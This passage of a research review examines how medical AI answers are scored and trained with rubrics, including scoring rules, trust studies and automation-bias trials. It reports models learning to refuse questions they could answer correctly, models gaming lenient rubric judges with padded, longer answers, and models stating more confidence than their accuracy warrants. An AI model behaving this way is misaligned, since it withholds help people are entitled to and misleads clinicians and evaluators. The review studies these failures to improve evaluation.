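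Heavy penalties for wrong answers can also teach a model to refuse questions it could answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on trivia questions with 1 point for a right answer, a deduction for a wrong one and 0 for refusing. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

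The training set also contained many questions that the model usually got wrong, so answering everything lost points on average. Refusing every question was the quickest way to stop the losses, and the model learned to do that before it learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. A larger model collapsed in the same way but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. A medical model that collapsed like this would reply "follow local guidance" to every question about treatment, including those it could answer.

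Che and colleagues designed the mix of questions to make answering a losing strategy and restricted the model's first word to a choice between answering and refusing. Collapse need not happen under other conditions. *Honesty over Accuracy* used the same kind of reward, on medical questions among others, and produced models whose caution varied with the penalty. Even so, an evaluator who penalises wrong doses should also count how often a model withholds a dose it could have given correctly.

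### Four remedies compared

**Giving credit only for correct values** sets *a* to 0. This is the simplest change, and it stops a wrong dose from earning points just for being stated, but someone must decide which values are correct. Where authorities differ, as on the length of a nitrofurantoin course, the criterion should accept any defensible value, or correct answers will lose credit. Without a penalty for wrong values, the scheme still has the flaw that Kalai and colleagues describe, because a guess can earn points but cannot lose them.

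A single penalty deducts as many points for a slightly long course of antibiotics as for a tenfold overdose. Scaling penalties to harm avoids this. Suppose a correct dose is worth 8 points, the marker catches every error, and the penalties are NOHARM's weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm. Guessing then gains points on average only above 11% certainty when an error would cause mild harm, 50% for moderate harm and 75% for severe harm. This is closer to how a careful doctor behaves, since most people would want to be surer of a chemotherapy dose than of an antacid dose.

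The direction of an error can matter as well. In the *Nature* paper's example, overestimating a lift's weight limit on a sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. Doses are similar, except that sometimes the underdose is the dangerous error. The weakness of this remedy is that someone has to grade the harm. Kalai and colleagues think matching penalties to real harm is impractical for general benchmarks, and they prefer a stated penalty, even a somewhat arbitrary one. A medical rubric covers a narrower field, so the attempt seems more worthwhile there.

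An answer of "it depends on kidney function" deserves credit when it is justified. Suppose the doctor with the urinary infection patient had not mentioned her creatinine clearance. The best answer would recommend nitrofurantoin if her clearance is above a stated limit and fosfomycin if it is below. That answer is cautious and specific, and a marker can check every part of it. But if the record gives her clearance as 25, "it depends on kidney function" is an evasion and should earn nothing. A fair criterion would therefore give credit only if the fact is missing from the record, it would change the treatment, and the answer explains how.

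Published rubrics can include this kind of logic. The specialists who rated actions for NOHARM could mark some as contingent on others, or as alternatives or contraindications, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies how actions depend on one another in real care.

Credit for caution also changes the threshold. If a justified "it depends" earns 2 points in the strict scheme, stating a single dose has a higher expected score only above 80% certainty. This credit may also influence models more than penalties do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the credit for abstaining affected models' choices far more than the penalty for errors.

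Giving too much credit for admitted uncertainty could teach a model to refuse every question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with full marks for either a correct answer or admitted uncertainty, so always refusing would have earned the top score. The model still answered 45% of the questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. This is encouraging, but it would be unwise to rely on a model not learning to refuse everything.

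**Stated confidence, marked with a proper scoring rule.** The model always gives a dose, along with its probability of being right. A scoring rule is *proper* if the model can't raise its expected score by stating anything other than the probability it really believes, and *strictly proper* if every other statement lowers it. The best-known example is the Brier rule. In the form that Che and colleagues use, the score is

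$$S = 1 - (Y - q)^2$$

where *q* is the stated probability, and *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the dose a model recommends has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it scores 0.84 when right and 0.64 when wrong, for an average of 0.76. If it overstates its confidence as 0.95, it scores almost 1 when right but only about 0.10 when wrong, which lowers its average to 0.64.

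The Brier rule scores only how well a model's stated probability matches whether its answer is right, so a model that deliberately gives a wrong dose and states a probability of 0 gets a perfect score of 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for being right, and prove that it must be more than 1 point for better answers to always score higher. With a reward of 2 points, a model that gives a dose with a 60% chance of being right, and states that probability, averages 1.96, while the model with the deliberately wrong dose still gets 1.

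This remedy needs a number, and most medical answers don't include one. The antibiotic test by Hambrick and colleagues showed that verbal caution is a poor substitute. Claude put a caveat in every answer, so the caveat couldn't help anyone decide which dose to check.

Proper scoring also doesn't set how confident a model must be before its answer is used, which is arguably an advantage. The evaluator scores the probabilities without having to set a penalty, and whoever uses the model chooses the threshold. A hospital could show an antacid dose when the model is at least 80% confident, require 99% for a chemotherapy drug, and send everything below those limits to a pharmacist.

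## Do clinicians and patients take confidence and length for accuracy?

A stated probability is useful only if readers take notice of it. Without one, they have to judge the text by other features, such as how sure it sounds and how much detail it gives. Researchers often change several of these features at once, which makes it hard to tell which one readers responded to.

The sentence "Her creatinine clearance is high enough for this drug" can be changed in three ways without affecting whether the drug suits her. Replacing "is" with "is probably" makes the *tone* less confident. Adding her result and the drug's limit gives more *detail*. Adding "I am 90% sure" states a *probability*.

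### What lay readers trust

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how members of the public judge accurate and inaccurate answers. They gave GPT-3, now a very old model, 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with an answer from a doctor or GPT-3, without knowing which.

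| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Share of readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Completeness, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Average length in words | 46.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 |

The gaps between the doctors' answers and the low-accuracy answers could all be due to chance. Length can't explain the high trust in GPT-3, because its answers were slightly shorter than the doctors'. Readers found GPT-3's answers easier to understand, rating even the low-accuracy ones 4.48 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and clipped phrases, so readers may have trusted GPT-3's answers simply because they were written more clearly.

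The result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybe" votes from the four physicians still went into the low-accuracy group. Six other physicians, who rated GPT-3's answers and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. It is more worrying that participants trusted GPT-3's accurate answers only 0.2 points more than its other answers.

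In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated newer models' answers to 30 posts from a medical forum on Reddit, without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
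| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians' accuracy ratings differed by about half a point between the best and worst model, but lay trust differed by only 0.15. Lay people did notice detail, since their actionability ratings put the models in the same order as the physicians' completeness ratings. But within each model's answers, lay actionability barely correlated with accuracy (−0.19 to 0.11), so a patient finding an answer easy to act on is little evidence that it is right.

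Lay raters' trust rose with physician-rated accuracy for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47) but not for ChatGPT (0.03) or Claude (0.12). These figures are rough because each group's average ratings had a reliability of only about 0.5, which would limit the correlation to about 0.5 even if the two groups' underlying views matched perfectly. The lay raters were also young, with an average age of about 25.

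### Confident wording

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about five health problems, such as chest pain and heartburn. The replies varied in accuracy, in tone and in whether they carried a disclaimer. Accuracy affected trust the most. Inaccurate replies scored about 2 points lower on a 7-point trust scale, while tone made little difference.

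However, the participants tended to find the chatbot confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. If they didn't notice the difference, the study couldn't test the effect of tone. The replies also didn't cover every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, and everyone may have seen them in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate without having a clinician check.

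Some errors were also much harder to spot than others. Only 11% of participants thought the inaccurate advice about heartburn was accurate, but 27% thought the same of the inaccurate advice about chest pain, and 36% of that about a headache with disturbed vision. Mistakes about the last two problems are more likely to be dangerous.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) compared a human-like voice with a machine-like one in AI-assisted self-diagnosis. The voice had no effect. People's decisions depended on the direction of the recommendation, not its accuracy. This finding may not apply to confident wording, since a robotic voice can also read out a very confident sentence. The named source of the advice seems to matter slightly more. In the preregistered experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the source (a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT) explained about 3% of the variation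 in how credible people found the advice.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, fluent, assured language could plausibly make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong answer, but none of the studies the review identified tested this directly. The common claim that confident prose misleads doctors is therefore still mostly a reasonable guess.

General warnings lower trust, but they may not help people decide which answers to believe. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by about 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they described health risks specifically. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. The study measured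 trust in general, so it can't show whether the cards made people doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

### Longer answers and physicians' ratings

The best evidence on length comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. For each pair, they chose the better answer on each of five qualities or called it a tie. A system's *win difference* is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

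Feng and colleagues then split the comparisons by whether a system's answer was the longer or shorter of the two. In the table, the first number is for longer answers and the second is for shorter ones.

| Win difference (longer / shorter) | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35.9 / 17.2 | 2.1 / −23.2 | 7.1 / −20.9 | 6.1 / −25.5 |
| Completeness | 54.6 / 12.1 | 29.2 / −41.4 | 16.1 / −39.1 | 18.4 / −37.1 |
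| Clinical utility | 43.6 / 22.3 | 10.4 / −22.7 | −3.7 / −34.8 | 9.1 / −20.3 |
| Source quality | 55.6 / 30.6 | 4.6 / −26.8 | −0.9 / −44.3 | 6.0 / −25.3 |
| Verifiability | 43.5 / 28.1 | 8.0 / −18.0 | −6.3 / −32.0 | 0.0 / −18.7 |

Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer, but the three general-purpose models' margins were small enough to be due to chance. The result was clearer when their answers were shorter, with all three losing far more often than they won. OpenEvidence won more often than it lost whether its answer was longer or shorter, so length was not the only thing that mattered.

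Ratings of source quality moved by 25 to 43 points with length, compared with 19 to 32 for accuracy, so the figures don't support Feng and colleagues' description of source quality as the rating least sensitive to length. The size of this effect is odd because about two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations. They may have relied on guidelines named in the text, which a longer answer has more room to mention, or a fuller answer may have made a good impression that raised every rating.

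The pattern doesn't prove that the physicians were biased. A longer answer may contain more correct and relevant facts, in which case they were right to prefer it for completeness. A short answer may also be less accurate, because leaving out an exception can make its main statement wrong for some patients. But the median comparison took 127 seconds, which is not long to read two answers and check their facts.

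The choice of opponents could also produce part of the effect. GPT-5.5 had the lowest accuracy ratings overall, and its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, which may partly explain the low ratings. If every pairing were equally common, GPT-5.5 would be the opponent in about 45% of the comparisons where Claude's answer was longer, but in only about 15% of those where it was shorter. Claude would then do better with longer answers partly because it more often faced a weaker opponent. Weighting the pairings equally within each length group would remove this problem, but weighting them equally only across the whole sample would not.

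Some evidence counts against a length effect. In the diabetes study described earlier, the chatbot's answers were longer than the clinicians' and scored higher, but Guo and colleagues adjusted for word count and found that it did not explain the difference in scores. This adjustment is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the chatbot's answers differed from the clinicians' in many other ways.

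A better test would start with one correct answer and change only what is added to it. For the woman with a urinary infection and healthy kidneys, the versions might be:

| Version | Added text | Expected accuracy rating if only content matters | Expected rating if length itself persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None; only the drug, dose and duration | Baseline | Baseline |
| Padded | The same advice again in other words | Same | Higher |
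| Fuller and correct | The right kidney limit and the warning signs | Same or higher | Higher |
| Fuller but wrong | The warning signs and a wrong kidney limit | Lower | Could be higher |

Each physician would see one randomly chosen version, and the three longer versions would have the same number of words. If the padded version scored higher for accuracy than the short one, length would be the cause. Comparing the two fuller versions would show how often physicians notice a wrong number in a detailed answer. The same design could test tone if each version were written in both firm and tentative wording.

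### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Ratings show which answer doctors prefer, but not whether they would act on a wrong one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, tested this with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

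Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they appeared, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

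The trial doesn't show what made the wrong advice persuasive, since both groups received ChatGPT's usual prose. An earlier experiment suggests that doctors will defer to a machine even when it gives no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably helped build trust.

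More detail doesn't reliably protect doctors from an AI's errors, even when it is meant to help them check the answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with citations. In the study, 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease on their own. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

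In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the sources supported the model, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, the physician did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources after seeing the model's answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously, in which case the citations weren't the reason they changed their answers. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them, or with no sources at all.

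Deferring to a model can be reasonable. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions on difficult cases. A doctor who is right about half the time would do better on average by following advice that is right 70% of the time. But she would also follow it in the 30% of cases where it is wrong, unless she could identify those cases from the answer.

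### Stated probability and calibration

One trial suggests that doctors make use of information about how accurate a model's advice is likely to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

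The trial tested these aids together, so the rating for each case may account for only part of the effect. That rating was an average of estimates from three models of different families, not ChatGPT's estimate alone. This may be an advantage, since a model that makes a mistake may also express high confidence in it.

People are only slightly more confident in their decisions when an AI system's certainty is high. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. Among those who saw no explanation of the AI's advice, the average was 5.88 when the system's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites other experiments in which expressions of uncertainty improved both people's accuracy and their trust, provided the expressions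 were reliable.

Whether they are reliable is a question of calibration. A common way to measure it is to group answers by the confidence the model states, and compare that confidence with the share of answers that are right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k \rvert$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total, $\text{acc}_k$ is the share that are right and $\text{conf}_k$ is the average stated confidence. Suppose a model recommends 100 doses. It states 95% confidence for 50 of them and gets 40 right, and 70% for the other 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the error is 12.5 points.

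Even when a model's calibration error is low, its stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gets 70% of its doses right and states 70% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help in deciding which doses to check.

Several findings suggest that models tend to express too much confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews this research, including a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. For illustration, ChatGPT 5.3 matched the guideline in 64% of its answers on anti-clotting drugs, so a stated confidence of 94% would have been 30 points too high. But the 94% comes from much older models, and current ones may be better calibrated, or may do better on common doses than on rare ones.

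According to the same review, Ulmer and colleagues found that models hedge little because their answers favour a helpful, decisive tone. None of ChatGPT's answers in the antibiotic test acknowledged uncertainty, which fits this pattern. Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user's words were anxious. If that holds for medical questions, a frightened patient with chest pain would be less likely to be told how uncertain the answer is than someone asking calmly about heartburn.

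## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

Models sound confident and write at length partly because of how developers train them. Since 2025, several groups have trained medical models directly on rubric scores, so a flaw in a rubric can now change what a model writes as well as how it ranks.

### From rubric to training signal

The method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program produces something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned a high one. Many of the medical studies use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It has five steps:

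1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge model marks each answer against each criterion in the rubric.
3. A formula turns the marks for each answer into a reward, $r_i$.
4. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

5. It then adjusts the model slightly, so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ become less likely.

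Only the comparison within the group matters. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question, and training can reinforce a bad answer if the others score even lower.

Suppose a model writes six answers about the woman with a urinary infection and a creatinine clearance of 25. Four are vague, one recommends nitrofurantoin, and one is correct and gets full marks. Under the small rubrics from the earlier example, the values of $A_i$ would be:

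| Rubric | Each vague answer | Wrong drug | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | −0.71 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Correctness | −0.63 | +0.45 | +2.06 |
| Correctness with a penalty | −0.39 | −0.65 | +2.23 |

The presence rubric pushes the model towards the wrong drug as strongly as towards the right one, so it never corrects the error. The correctness rubric also pushes the model towards the wrong answer at first, because that answer scores higher than vague ones. That should change once the model stops writing vague answers, because the wrong answer will then score below average.

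### The heart-focused study

Ahmadi and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on questions about the heart. After a first stage that taught it the answer format, the model went through 1,000 rounds of GRPO with six answers per question. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checked one criterion at a time. In the most successful version, the reward was

$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 26}\right), \qquad \hat{s} = \max(0,\; s - 0.5\rho)$$

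where *s* is the share of the positive points that the answer earned, *ρ* is the share of the penalty points that it triggered, and *n* is the number of criteria.

Partial credit is essential. When the researchers applied an all-or-nothing reward to 6,000 training answers, only 21 scored above zero, so the model would have learned nothing from most groups. They also say the last part of the formula, a bonus for long rubrics, makes the model learn more from hard questions. But *n* is the same for all six answers to a question, so the bonus cancels out in step 4 and can't explain the improvement.

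On 500 heart-related HealthBench questions that were not used in training, accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502. Every F1 in the results equals 2*a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the accuracy, so the reported rise in F1 from 0.532 to 0.668 is not separate evidence. The same judge model marked the answers in training and in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts.

A practising clinician then rated the trained model's answers to 56 held-out questions from 1 to 5:

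| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Patient communication | 4.05 |
| Clinical correctness | 3.84 |
| Actionability | 3.75 |
| Completeness | 3.59 |
| Emergency referral (32 relevant cases) | 3.53 |
| Safety | 3.52 |
| Awareness of context | 2.64 |

The clinician rated the model half a point higher on communication than on safety. That gap is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that training caused it. The clinician did not rate the original model's answers, so the gap may have been wider or narrower before training. Mixing in the original model's answers to the same 56 questions, without labels, would have shown whether the gap changed. The clinician may also be stricter about safety than about communication. The paper calls the reviewer independent, but she is also one of its authors.

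The study's headline safety figure is too reassuring. According to the abstract, fewer than 2% of the answers (one of 56) were unsafe. But the clinician judged that eight answers (14%) could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. The most common failure was not asking for missing information (nine cases), and five answers left out a needed emergency referral. Only one answer contained an incorrect fact, so invented detail was not the main problem here.

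### Health-SCORE and other trained models

Writing a separate rubric for every question is expensive. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar HealthBench criteria and condensed them into 29 general ones. A model picks the criteria relevant to each conversation, about 11 or 12 on average. An answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses one for each undesirable one.

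Several of the 29 criteria concern treatment. One requires an alternative drug at a suitable dose when a patient has abnormal organ function, which is what the woman with the urinary infection needed. Others require appropriate monitoring and penalise needless length. But the criteria use the words "appropriate" or "correct" without giving the value, and they all count equally, as in the Chinese test.

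Yang and colleagues tested the trained models against the physicians' original criteria, which is a fairer test than reusing their own. Training on Health-SCORE worked about as well as training on the physicians' criteria. Selecting the relevant criteria mattered a lot. On HealthBench's health data tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with selected criteria and 0.051 with all 29. GPT-5, which the researchers did not train, scored 0.597 when its prompt listed the selected criteria and 0.486 when it listed them all. A model's score can therefore rise by 11 points without any new medical knowledge, just because the prompt better describes what to cover.

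Other groups report large gains too. *ConRub-Med* (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's hardest subset, by 32.68 points to about 39 out of 100. Two experts rated 99.3% of its criteria as clinically relevant, though that doesn't show the resulting answers were better. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B marked its own answers to the easier HealthBench questions and was trained on those marks. It then scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on the hard questions. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned the style of HealthBench's rubrics as well as how to give better medical advice.

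### Lenient judges and longer answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of side effects. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three newer models then checked the judges' scores.

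At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited the model with meeting. With the weak judge, all three checkers rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the strong judge also did better on HealthBench, where it reached 0.316. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277.

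The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted something as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. For instance, a lenient judge might accept "come back if you get worse" when the criterion requires a same-day visit for fever or flank pain.

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. In the strong-judge run, models that compared answers using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but the same models without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they rated the two models from 1 to 7 as follows:

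| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The number of false claims also grew, mainly because the answers made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false hardly changed as the model met more of the criteria that reward content. A longer answer can still be more dangerous, because one wrong instruction may be enough to harm a patient.

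Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this, because "presence-based" criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Their term is broader than the one used here because it includes criteria that require a particular fact. Those criteria carried 49.4% of the weight, and an answer with the wrong fact should fail them. Only about 41% of the weight was on criteria for topics, lists, disclaimers and style. The larger problem is probably that the rubrics have too few penalties, so an answer that contains the required fact keeps its points even if it adds false claims.

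There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers ran each training setup once, and they describe the link with rubric design as a correlation. They also told the judges that had no rubric to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That instruction is medically sensible, but it builds in some preference for the original model. The preference was much weaker on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics include more penalties. By majority vote, excluding ties, the judges preferred the original model on 57% of those questions.

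### Points that make up for a missed decision

After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria assess whether the answer gets the main decision right and states it clearly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the drop to the way rubrics add up points. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

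The researchers also edited the original model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a test or drug without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, changes no larger than that from a simple paraphrase. This is close to direct evidence that rubrics reward empty detail, although the edits did not include wrong doses.

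They then grouped the criteria without changing their wording, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group and adding a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8. Both scores are well below the original model's 54.1, because an answer can still make up for failing one group by passing others. A model marked all of these answers, so the size of the drop from 54.1 depends partly on that model.

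Training on rubrics doesn't always do this kind of damage. In the same study, a model trained on rubrics for creative and other writing improved on the equivalent measure. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers from the medical data, with no rubric reward, its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3, so the data didn't cause the fall. *ConRub-Med* also improved by 17.41 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where extra text can't earn points.

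### Correcting for length

OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, the company ran several of its models at different settings for wordiness and measured how much the score rose with length. The adjustment is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - k \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where *L* is the average length of the answers in characters. The value of *k* is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians agreed on. An average below 2,000 characters raises the score.

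| Model | Average length, HealthBench | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 38.4 |
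| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score in the table and the lowest adjusted one. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's everyday models, so they are best compared with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote shorter HealthBench answers than GPT-5.5 Instant but had a higher raw score, so higher scores don't require longer answers.

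The length adjustment does little to discourage false precision, because a wrong dose is about as long as the right one. "100 mg by mouth twice daily for 5 days" has 38 characters, which lowers a HealthBench score by about 0.2 points. In the small presence rubric, giving a drug, dose and duration earns 35 points out of 100, whether or not they are right. Training on the adjusted score could even make answers slightly worse, because a 150-character warning about when the dose would be unsafe loses 0.9 points and gains none unless a criterion rewards it.

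An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the same conclusion. Halving the maximum answer length during training made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria barely changed, from 26.0 to 27.1. The experiment limited length instead of deducting points for it, so it did not test OpenAI's formula, but it suggests that a model can fit the same poorly chosen content into less space.

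Counting false claims directly is more promising. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per answer. The two models' HealthBench answers were almost the same length, so a length adjustment would probably miss the extra claims.

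OpenAI used a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, including answers to a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. This kind of check can catch a wrong dose that no rubric writer foresaw, if the grader finds the right reference and detects the mismatch.

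## How reliable is the verdict of a small panel of clinicians?

One clinician rated the heart-focused model's answers, and three rated each action in NOHARM. In June 2026, two larger panels reached opposite conclusions about whether specialised clinical tools or general-purpose models give doctors better answers. The July version of NOHARM reported a third result.

### Three evaluations

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June, researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with Google's AI search summaries, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot of a widely used medical reference. The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' criticisms and the researchers' replies, describes the test in detail. The researchers took 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU's internal version of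 GPT at work. Twelve US clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer, which gave 1,800 ratings.

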